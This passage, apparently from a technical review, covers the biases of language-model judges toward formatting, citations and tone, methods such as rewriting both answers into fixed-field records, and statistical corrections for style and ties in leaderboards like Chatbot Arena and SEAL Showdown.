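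Separate scoring may also look worse on the ordinary pairs than it is, because the judges gave whole-number scores and many answers tied. In a further test with finer scores and no ties in the human verdicts, direct comparison still did better, but by less than four points when GPT-4o was the judge.

PREPAIR needs three calls for a single pair. In a larger evaluation it adds proportionally fewer calls, because the judge can reuse its assessment of an answer in every comparison. Comparing ten models on one prompt requires 45 comparisons if each pair appears once, and PREPAIR adds only ten assessments.

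### Do general remedies reduce a preference for formatting?

Evaluators often use remedies that do not target style, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared an ordinary prompt with eight remedies across five judges. The remedies included showing the answers in both orders, taking several votes, providing scoring criteria, asking for reasoning, and combining some of these.

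Soumik measured the judges' preference for formatting with 50 pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other in Markdown with headings, lists and bold text. The judges saw each pair in both orders. The score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for plain prose, so zero means no overall preference. Two people also chose between the answers in 30 of these pairs.

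| Judge | Formatting score, ordinary prompt | Markdown chosen in the 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 53% |
| Two people | not measured | 57% |

Four of the five judges favored Markdown more than the human raters did. The human check is small, and its two raters, one of whom was Soumik, agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. The margin of error on the 57% figure is about 13 percentage points, so the gap between judges and humans is clear for the Gemini models but uncertain for Llama.

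Some preference for Markdown may be reasonable, because lists and headings can make technical answers easier to follow. The judges' preference was generally strongest for technical and factual questions and weakest for creative writing. Claude always chose Markdown in mathematics but had no overall preference in creative writing.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for Markdown most consistently, but a lot of it remained. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude's from 0.68 to 0.49. Combining reasoning, scoring criteria and showing each pair in both orders best matched human verdicts on 400 MT-Bench pairs, raising Claude's agreement from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. However, Claude's preference for Markdown rose slightly with this combination, to 0.73, so a judge's agreement with people can improve without its preference for formatting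 weakening.

Showing each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdict reversed lowered all five judges' accuracy on 200 adversarial pairs by 1.5 to 11 points. Each pair had a clear winner, so every tie counted as an error.

Soumik recommends removing formatting differences before the comparison or telling the judge to ignore them, but tested neither. Yin and colleagues' formatting warning caused small losses, which is a reason to test such an instruction before using it.

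### Rewriting both answers

If the judge never sees the style, it does not have to ignore it. Zhao and colleagues' rewriting method, TRACE, uses two calls to the model. In the first, the model turns both answers into records with the same fixed fields:

- the final answer
- the facts that support it
- the reasoning that connects those facts
- missing or weak support
- unsupported claims
- remaining uncertainty

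In this call, the model must leave out citations, source titles, formatting and polish. In the second call, the model compares the two records without seeing the original answers and chooses a winner or a tie. It may consider correctness, completeness of support and specific reasoning, but not presentation.

On the 100 moderate pairs, five judges using TRACE chose the more complete answer in 96.5% to 100% of comparisons. Claude, which had fallen to 71.5% at the fourth step of the prompt ladder, reached 100%. Rewriting also removed the preference for citations on same-content pairs, and the three commercial judges rated every one of those pairs a tie.

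An earlier version of TRACE kept only information relevant to correctness in its record. Zhao and colleagues found that this could discard the differences in support that the judge was meant to assess.

The main objection is that the first call already does part of the judging. In the Black Seminoles example, a good record of the cited answer would list the link between the Mascogos and the Black Seminoles as missing, which leaves the second call little to decide. The model also rewrites both answers in the same call, so it can compare them while filling in the fields. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the high scores do not show how much each call contributes. A useful test would rewrite each answer in a separate call, remove the field for missing support, and check whether the judge still chooses the better answer.

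This objection affects where an evaluator should look for errors, though it doesn't make the final verdicts wrong. The second call cannot check the original text, so it cannot correct the first call if that call misses a flaw or invents one. The evaluator should therefore keep the original answers and compare a sample of them with their records.

TRACE uses about four times as many tokens as a single comparison and costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much. With GPT-5.5, it cost roughly $19 to $22 per 1,000 comparisons. The mild warning at the second step of the ladder needs only one call and did almost as well on the moderate pairs, with 96.5% to 100% for the same five judges. TRACE therefore makes more sense for checking a sample, or for material where a warning has failed.

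Rewriting also has mixed effects on self-preference. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a third model rewrote the answers of two competing models in the same style. With one style, the self-preference score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7% to 7.2%, and with another, that of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 8.4% to 5.9%. The remaining preference may come from the content of the answers.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that rewriting could strengthen a judge's preference for its own answers. They looked at questions about long stories where the judge's own answer was wrong and the competing answer was right. Replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge choose that answer less often. But when the judge paraphrased the competing answer in its own style, it chose its own wrong answer more often. They suggest that once the styles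 matched, the judge favoured the answer it agreed with.

An evaluator should therefore use a third model to rewrite both answers, and should not expect this to correct a judge's mistaken beliefs.

### A worked example

TraceJudgeBench tests citations rather than assertive wording. Tone is harder to remove because a word that is just a habit of speech in one sentence can be part of the claim in another.

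Suppose a user asks why their bread dough hasn't risen after two hours. Answer A is "The yeast is definitely dead. Throw the dough away and start again with fresh yeast." Answer B is "I think the yeast may be dead, but a cold kitchen could also be the cause. Perhaps test the yeast by stirring some into warm water with a little sugar. If it is alive, it should foam within about ten minutes."

Answer B is better because the user's description fits both causes and B offers a way to tell them apart. The evaluator wants to remove the difference in tone without removing that advantage.

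| Wording | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "definitely" in A | Remove | It adds emphasis but no evidence |
| "The yeast is dead" in A | Keep as a flat claim | Adding "may" would correct A's mistake |
| "I think" in B | Remove | "May" already expresses the doubt |
| "may be" and "could also be" in B | Keep the doubt | Either cause is possible |
| "Perhaps" in B | Remove | It softens the advice but does not qualify a claim |
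| "If it is alive" in B | Keep the condition | The result of the test depends on it |
| "about ten minutes" in B | Keep | The time is approximate |

In a common form, the two answers become:

- **A:** Cause: the yeast is dead. Advice: throw the dough away and start again with fresh yeast.
- **B:** Cause: possibly dead yeast, possibly a cold kitchen. Advice: stir some of the yeast into warm water with a little sugar. Live yeast foams within about ten minutes.

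A rewriter that deleted every hedge would make B give two conflicting diagnoses, that the yeast is dead and that the cold kitchen is to blame. A judge could then reasonably prefer A. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a prompt that carries this risk. The prompt neutralises the style of sentences from peer reviews to hide whether a person or an AI wrote them, and one of its rules is "NO modal hedges", meaning words such as "may" and "might". In an evaluation, the same rule would turn "the result may be due to chance" into a much stronger criticism.

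Word lists can help find wording to consider changing. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) classifies "might", "perhaps" and "seems" as hedged, "likely" and "suggests" as neutral, and "definitely" and "obvious" as confident. But replacing a word with one from another group can change the claim. For example, "likely" expresses a higher probability than "might".

The rewriter may not need to preserve every degree of uncertainty. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied how hedges relate to 13 models' internal confidence. They estimated this confidence by sampling more answers to the same question and checking how often these contradicted the original sentence. They ranked each model's hedges by average confidence, treating unhedged sentences as one category, and compared the rankings across tasks.

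For most models, the rankings were fairly consistent across tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rankings had an average correlation of 0.86 between tasks, where 1 means the same order. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell to 0.39, and for Qwen3-32B it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. For these models, the presence of a hedge therefore carried fairly stable information, but the choice of hedge carried much less. This supports using a single marker such as "possibly" in the rewritten text, as long as the rewriter keeps any stated probability or reason for doubt.

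Which wording can be removed also depends on the criterion. An evaluator comparing only correctness can remove "I think" from "I think the capital is Canberra", but must keep it when assessing how well an answer helps readers decide what to trust.

A prompt for removing tone also needs to tell the model not to correct errors, change figures, or add or delete doubt about a factual claim. Tripathi and colleagues gave the first two instructions when they had a model make answers more assertive. Rewriting each answer in a separate call prevents the model from copying a fact or qualification from the other answer.

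The evaluator can then test the whole procedure on pairs with known verdicts. Pairs that differ only in tone should become ties, and the better answer should still win in control pairs. The test should also include pairs that differ only in a justified hedge, such as "the yeast may be dead" against "the yeast is dead". If the judge calls those ties after the rewriting but not before, the rewriter has probably removed part of the answer's content.

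## Turning verdicts into a ranking: style and ties

Rewriting adds work to every comparison, and it cannot help with votes already cast on the original answers. An analyst can still correct for style when turning the verdicts into a ranking. The analyst also has to decide how to count ties. The style correction and the treatment of ties can each change which model ranks higher.

### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry model

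To control for style, the analyst adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula, which otherwise depends only on the two models' strengths, θ:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B + γ × style difference))

The style difference can be in any feature the analyst can measure in both answers, such as length. The coefficient γ (gamma) shows how strongly that feature affects the verdicts. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the strengths and the coefficient that together fit the verdicts best. It can separate the models' strengths from the effect of style because each model's answers vary in style. If A beats B more often when its answer is much longer than when the lengths are similar, the regression attributes the difference in win rate to length.

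Suppose A's strength is 0.2 above B's and A's style adds another 0.4. The total is 0.6, so A wins 65% of the comparisons. With the style difference set to zero, A would win 55%, and its lead on the Elo scale would shrink from 104 points to 35.

The smaller lead also takes many more votes to establish. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of votes needed, not counting ties, is 2.63 divided by the square of the margin, where the margin is the win rate's distance from one half. That many votes gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A win rate of 65% takes about 120 votes to establish, and one of 55% takes about 1,060. An evaluation that was large enough before the style correction may therefore be too small after it.

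### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced this correction to Chatbot Arena in 2024. LMSYS, the group behind the site, wanted to know why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. It controlled for four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of Markdown headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, it calculated

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

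Dividing the difference between the two answers' feature values by their sum makes it relative to the size of those values. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens get a value of 0.33 (ignoring the sign), while answers of 500 and 520 tokens get 0.02, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. The formula divides zero by zero when neither answer has the feature, so an analyst who copies it needs a rule for those pairs.

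LMSYS then put the features on a common scale so that their coefficients could be compared. The table shows the coefficients from fits that include different features.

| Features in the fit | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length mattered far more than formatting. If one unit on the common scale is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would beat an equally strong model's answer about 56% of the time. The coefficient for lists more than tripled when length was left out of the fit, probably because longer answers contain more lists, so the coefficient included some of the effect of length.

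The correction changed many ranks, as the next table shows. Several models can share a rank.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Grok-2 | 2 → 5 | 2 → 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell furthest, which suggests that they owed much of their rank to long, well-formatted answers. But the size of a change depends on which features are corrected for. On all prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when LMSYS corrected only for length, to 8th only for formatting, and to 10th for both.

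LMSYS credits length-controlled AlpacaEval, also from 2024, with using the technique earlier. AlpacaEval is an automatic leaderboard on which a model judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The length-controlled version estimates the win rate a model would have if its answers were as long as the baseline's. It divides the difference in length by its standard deviation and applies the function tanh, which levels off at 1. If the standard deviation is 200 tokens, an answer 200 tokens longer than the baseline's gets 0.76 and one 1,000 tokens longer gets almost exactly 1, so a few extremely long answers cannot dominate the fit. Unlike LMSYS's formula, this one gives a 20-token difference the same value whether the answers are 20 and 40 tokens long or 500 and 520.

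### Llama 4 Maverick and the control for tone

In April 2025 the site, by then called LMArena and now Arena, faced questions about Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick. Users had voted on a version named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena described this version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the version that Meta had released for download, and updated its policies.

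Two weeks later, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended style control to emojis and emotional tone. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, with instructions to ignore the user's messages and how positive the subject itself was. When these features were added to the fit, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which writes more neutrally, rose.

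Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. This could put a careful model at a disadvantage, since the classifier counted calm, factual and objective answers as neutral. But tone is sometimes part of the task. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants a harsh answer.

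The Maverick case shows why a fixed list of style features can become outdated. A developer who knows that the ranking corrects for length and lists can still gain votes through cheerfulness. Developers can also gain rank in ways unrelated to style. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores on Arena. A developer who tests ten equally good versions and publishes only the highest score benefits from luck, and a style correction would not remove that advantage.

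### Length, formatting and waiting time on SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard, but its votes come from people using Scale's own chat application. The application occasionally shows them two answers, one from the model they were already using and one from another. They can prefer either answer or choose "both good" or "both bad". An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%.

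Scale corrects for length, Markdown and loading time. It also includes a term for any advantage the model already in the conversation has. The table shows how each style correction changed the ranking of 13 models.

| Model | No style correction | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
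| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote long answers and did worse when Scale corrected for length. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text without Markdown, so correcting for formatting alone raised it from ninth to fifth. The ordinary version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked last without style correction, though the 12 other models were all newer.

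Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may have taken the wait as a sign of deeper thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. Reasoning before answering takes longer and may also produce a better answer. Scale found that the thinking versions of Claude did better than the ordinary versions on difficult prompts. Correcting for loading time may therefore remove some of the credit these models earned for better answers.

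### Arena's current practice

Style control appears to be the default for Arena's main text leaderboard. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site controls for style by adding features to its Bradley-Terry model. In August 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the Search leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. This exception implies that style control was already the default elsewhere, and no entry up to late October 2026 reverses that default. It is unclear from the changelog whether the default also covers emojis and tone.

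Arena uses the same technique for other biases. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. Arena found that these votes favour the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier messages. It added a term for each bias in May, when the votes began to count towards the text, vision, search and document leaderboards. It leaves out comparisons where the user skips the vote, so these chats add wins and losses to the ranking but no ties.

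### What a style correction can miss

The correction covers only the features the analyst measures, and Arena and Scale do not list assertive wording among theirs. If two answers have the same length, formatting and cheerfulness, but one is assertive and the other hedged, all the measured differences are zero, so the fit treats any advantage of the assertive wording as strength. In the earlier example, the gap would stay at 0.6 instead of falling to 0.2.

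A style correction can also remove too much. LMSYS gives the example of a model explaining its steps on a reasoning question, which makes the answer longer and may also make it better. If three quarters of the style effect of 0.4 came from better content, the real gap would be 0.5 and the fair win rate 62%, but the corrected ranking would still imply 55%. It is impossible to tell from the votes alone how much of the effect came from better content.

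A single coefficient also averages over different tasks and users. Length may help when a user asks for a travel plan but hurt when a user asks for a phone number. An evaluator can fit separate coefficients for different types of prompt, though each is then estimated from fewer votes.

These limits matter more on Arena, where voters choose whichever answer they prefer, than in Remeli and Hardt's rankings, which style correction hardly changed.

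### Adding assertive and hedged wording

LMSYS notes that the extra features could include words associated with refusals, or features that a model extracts automatically. An analyst can add assertiveness either way, but it is simpler to count hedges such as "I think" and emphatic words such as "definitely". The count should be per 100 words so that the feature does not measure length again.

Word counts miss context, however. The "may" in "you may enter" gives permission rather than expressing doubt. A language model can instead rate each answer from very hedged to very assertive. Arena's tone classifier is a useful template. The prompt for assertiveness should tell the model to rate only the wording, not whether the claims are true, and should include an example for each step of the scale. The style difference is then A's rating minus B's. People should check a sample of the ratings, especially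 for correct answers, which a model might rate as more assertive because they match its own answers.

This works only if each model's tone varies. Suppose A is always assertive and B always hedges. The votes between them then determine only the total gap of 0.6. A strength gap of 0.2 with a style effect of 0.4 fits those votes as well as a strength gap of 0.6 with no style effect. Votes on other models whose tone varies can provide an estimate of the style effect, but only if voters react to tone the same way when they compare A and B.

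The evaluator can also create the missing variation by rewriting a random sample of each model's answers in the opposite tone and collecting verdicts on the rewrites as well. Because the sample is random, a difference in results suggests that the wording affected the verdicts, provided the rewriting preserves the content. LMSYS planned randomised trials of this kind for length and formatting.

Same-content pairs are a less reliable substitute. If the assertive version wins 70% of them, the coefficient is 0.85. Using it in the ranking would probably overcorrect, because real answers differ in many other ways that affect the verdict.

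Even a well-measured correction treats all hedges alike, so it would also remove any reward voters give for well-calibrated ones. An evaluator who values calibration needs to test for it separately.

### Counting ties

The Bradley-Terry model predicts only wins and losses, so the analyst needs a rule for ties. The simplest is to drop them. Another is to count each tie as half a win for each model, as Scale does. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes Arena's version, which counts every win or loss twice and every tie as one win and one loss. This gives the same scores as the half-win rule.

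Counting a tie as half a win for each model pulls win rates towards 50%. If 20% of comparisons are ties, a margin of ten percentage points among the rest shrinks to eight. The ranking stays the same if all the models tie equally often, but it can change if they don't.

| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate without ties | Win rate with half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 50 | 20 | 30 | 62.5% | 60% |
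| B against C | 40 | 38 | 22 | 64.5% | 59% |

Suppose models A and B are each compared with model C, and B loses less often than A but also wins less often. B can then rank higher than A if the analyst drops ties, but lower if each tie counts as half a win. Counting a tie as half a win is reasonable if it shows that two models are similar, and dropping it is reasonable if it shows nothing about them.

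### Modelling ties

The analyst can use a model that predicts ties, rather than choose a value for them. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes two classic models of this kind.

The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold, η (eta):

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(η − (θ_A − θ_B)))

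P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^(η + (θ_A − θ_B)))

The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With a threshold of zero, ties disappear and the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

The Davidson model, from 1970, treats a tie as a third outcome with a weight of its own. The parameter ν (nu) sets how common ties are:

P(A beats B) = e^θ_A / (e^θ_A + e^θ_B + ν × e^((θ_A + θ_B)/2))

P(tie) = ν × e^((θ_A + θ_B)/2) / (e^θ_A + e^θ_B + ν × e^((θ_A + θ_B)/2))

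In this model, the ratio of wins to losses is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. With ν at 0.5 and a strength gap of 0.2, A wins 44% of the comparisons, loses 36% and ties 20%. If the analyst drops the ties, A wins 55% of the rest, and fitting the Bradley-Terry model recovers the gap of 0.2. If the analyst instead counts each tie as half a win for each side, A's share is 54% and the estimated gap shrinks to 0.16.

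In both models, ties become rarer as the strength gap grows, but at different rates. The table uses a tie rate of 20% for equally strong language models.

| Strength gap | Ties, Rao-Kupper | Ties, Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.2 | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 13.9% |

Ameli and colleagues fitted both to 1.37 million Arena votes on 129 models, of which 20.4% were ties. Errors in predicting ties exceeded 10%, because a single tie parameter could not describe every pair of models. When they let the tendency to tie vary between models, the errors fell about a hundredfold.

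The better fit had less effect on the ranking. Ameli and colleagues compared the rankings from 12 statistical models in detail, and the top language models kept stable positions across them, while lower-ranked ones moved more. Allowing for correlations between the language models' performances changed the rankings more than the treatment of ties did.

The top ranks can be fragile even when models keep their positions under different formulas. Huang and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first on Chatbot Arena. They searched for the votes whose removal would affect the ranking most, so losing the same number at random would rarely have this effect. But if so few votes can decide first place, the evaluator should report the leading models as too close to separate.

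### Whether a draw means that the models are equal

Half-wins and both tie models assume that draws are more common between similar language models. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on three sets of Arena votes, covering text, search and images. Between 30% and 40% of the comparisons were draws.

Tang and colleagues used four rating systems, including Elo and a version of Bradley-Terry that updates after every vote. Each system went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating them. In such systems, a draw moves the two ratings closer together. If the stronger model had an expected score of 65%, a draw counts as 50%, so its rating falls. The researchers then repeated the test without updating the ratings after draws, although the systems still had to predict them.

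Ignoring draws improved prediction by an average of 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms, depending on the rating system. For Bradley-Terry on the search data, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Removing the same number of votes at random did not help, so the gain came from leaving out draws.

A prompt's difficulty and subjectivity predicted draws better than the difference between the two models' ratings did. GPT-4.1 scored 3,000 prompts on each from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 35% more likely on those with a subjectivity of 0. If both models can easily name the capital of Australia, a draw on that question shows little about which is stronger. Even among the 10% of comparisons with the largest rating differences, draws were only 4% to 11% less likely.

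Lee found a much closer link between ties and evenly matched models. Among pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 non-tie votes, the correlation between tie rate and margin was −0.575, so pairs with smaller margins tended to tie more often. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all these pairs, but 21.1% for those with a margin of ten percentage points or less.

The two results are compatible because Lee compared averages over hundreds of votes for each pair of models, which cancels out much of the variation between questions, while Tang and colleagues looked at single comparisons, where that variation remains. Even at a tie rate of 21%, the best prediction for any one comparison is that it will not be a tie. Knowing that two models are close therefore helps predict their tie rate, but is little help in predicting whether the next vote will be a tie.

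The range of model strength probably also matters. In Lee's data, the stronger model won about 82% of the decided votes in the median pair. In the text data of Tang and colleagues, the Bradley-Terry ratings correctly predicted only 61% of decided votes, which suggests that the models were usually much closer in strength. Under both tie models, the tie rate hardly changes over such small gaps. The two groups may also have counted "both are bad" votes differently.

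For a ranking, this evidence supports dropping ties or modelling them, because counting them as half-wins treats a tie on an easy question as evidence that the models are equally strong. It does not support deleting ties from the records. When Lee counted ties as half-wins, the smallest margins shrank further, which raised the number of votes needed in one example from 186 to 300. His figures for these small margins vary between parts of the paper, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. An evaluator should publish the tie rate for each pair of models and check whether the order changes under another rule. If it does, as with A and B above, the votes are not enough to determine which model is better.

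### Decisive judges

A "decisive" judge isn't always one that gives few ties, though few ties can make a judge seem more useful for ranking. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 judges, which were reward models and language models with different prompts. Each judge scored the answers of 63 systems to 500 prompts, and the resulting rankings were compared with Arena's ranking by human votes. The best judge put about 8% of the pairs of systems in a different order from Arena.

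They called a judge decisive if its win rates were more extreme than those of people. For example, when people preferred one system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. The calculation leaves out ties, so a judge can declare many ties and still count as decisive.

More decisive judges ranked the systems more accurately, with a correlation of 0.55. One reason may be that Arena's votes come from many people with different tastes, which pulls human win rates towards 50%, while a single judge applies one standard. The judge may also rely on simple signs that an answer comes from a strong system. Its verdicts would then be consistent but not based on the content of each answer.

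Decisiveness therefore doesn't prove competence, since a judge that always prefers assertive answers will also produce extreme win rates. Gera and colleagues measured favouritism separately, as the spread in how far a judge overrated or underrated particular systems. Judges with more favouritism produced rankings that agreed less with the reference ranking (a correlation of −0.56), but favouritism was almost unrelated to decisiveness. Most judges overrated one system, Athene-70B, and often put it first. The reference ranking is also limited because it reflects Arena users' preferences, not which answers were correct.

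### Using the share of ties in repeated votes

Ties also carry information when a judge compares the same two answers several times. If a model judge votes 12 times, a majority vote treats five wins for A, four for B and three ties the same as nine wins for A and three ties, although the second result is much clearer.

Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the whole distribution of votes. Their method has four steps:

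1. Measure the balance between votes for A and votes for B.
2. Measure the share of ties.
3. Convert both into probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie, using a version of the Davidson model fitted to a sample of pairs with known verdicts.
4. Choose the verdict with the lowest expected error, where mistaking a tie for a win counts as one point and reversing a preference counts as two.

Under this scoring, the method names a winner only if that answer has more than a 50% chance of being better. If the probabilities are 45% for A, 35% for B and 20% for a tie, it declares a tie. A tie is the least likely outcome, but choosing A would too often produce a two-point error.

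The table shows the average error with 12 votes per pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lower is better.

| Task | Majority vote | Calibrated method |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, English to German | 0.648 | 0.588 |
| Translation, Chinese to English | 0.527 | 0.497 |
| Factuality | 0.647 | 0.451 |
| Mathematics | 0.384 | 0.285 |

More votes did not always make the majority rule more accurate. On factuality, its error rose from 0.615 with four votes to 0.647 with 12, while the calibrated method's error fell from 0.487 to 0.451. Part of the calibrated method's advantage may come from its sample with known verdicts, which gives it information the majority rule lacks about how often a tie is correct.

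The calibration matters because the share of ties depends on the prompt. Dadkhahi and colleagues gave judges pairs of translations that people had rated as equal. With three slightly different prompts, ties made up 12.4%, 21.3% and 37.6% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts. Tie rates collected with different prompts are therefore not comparable, and an evaluator who changes the judge or rewords its prompt has to fit the method again.
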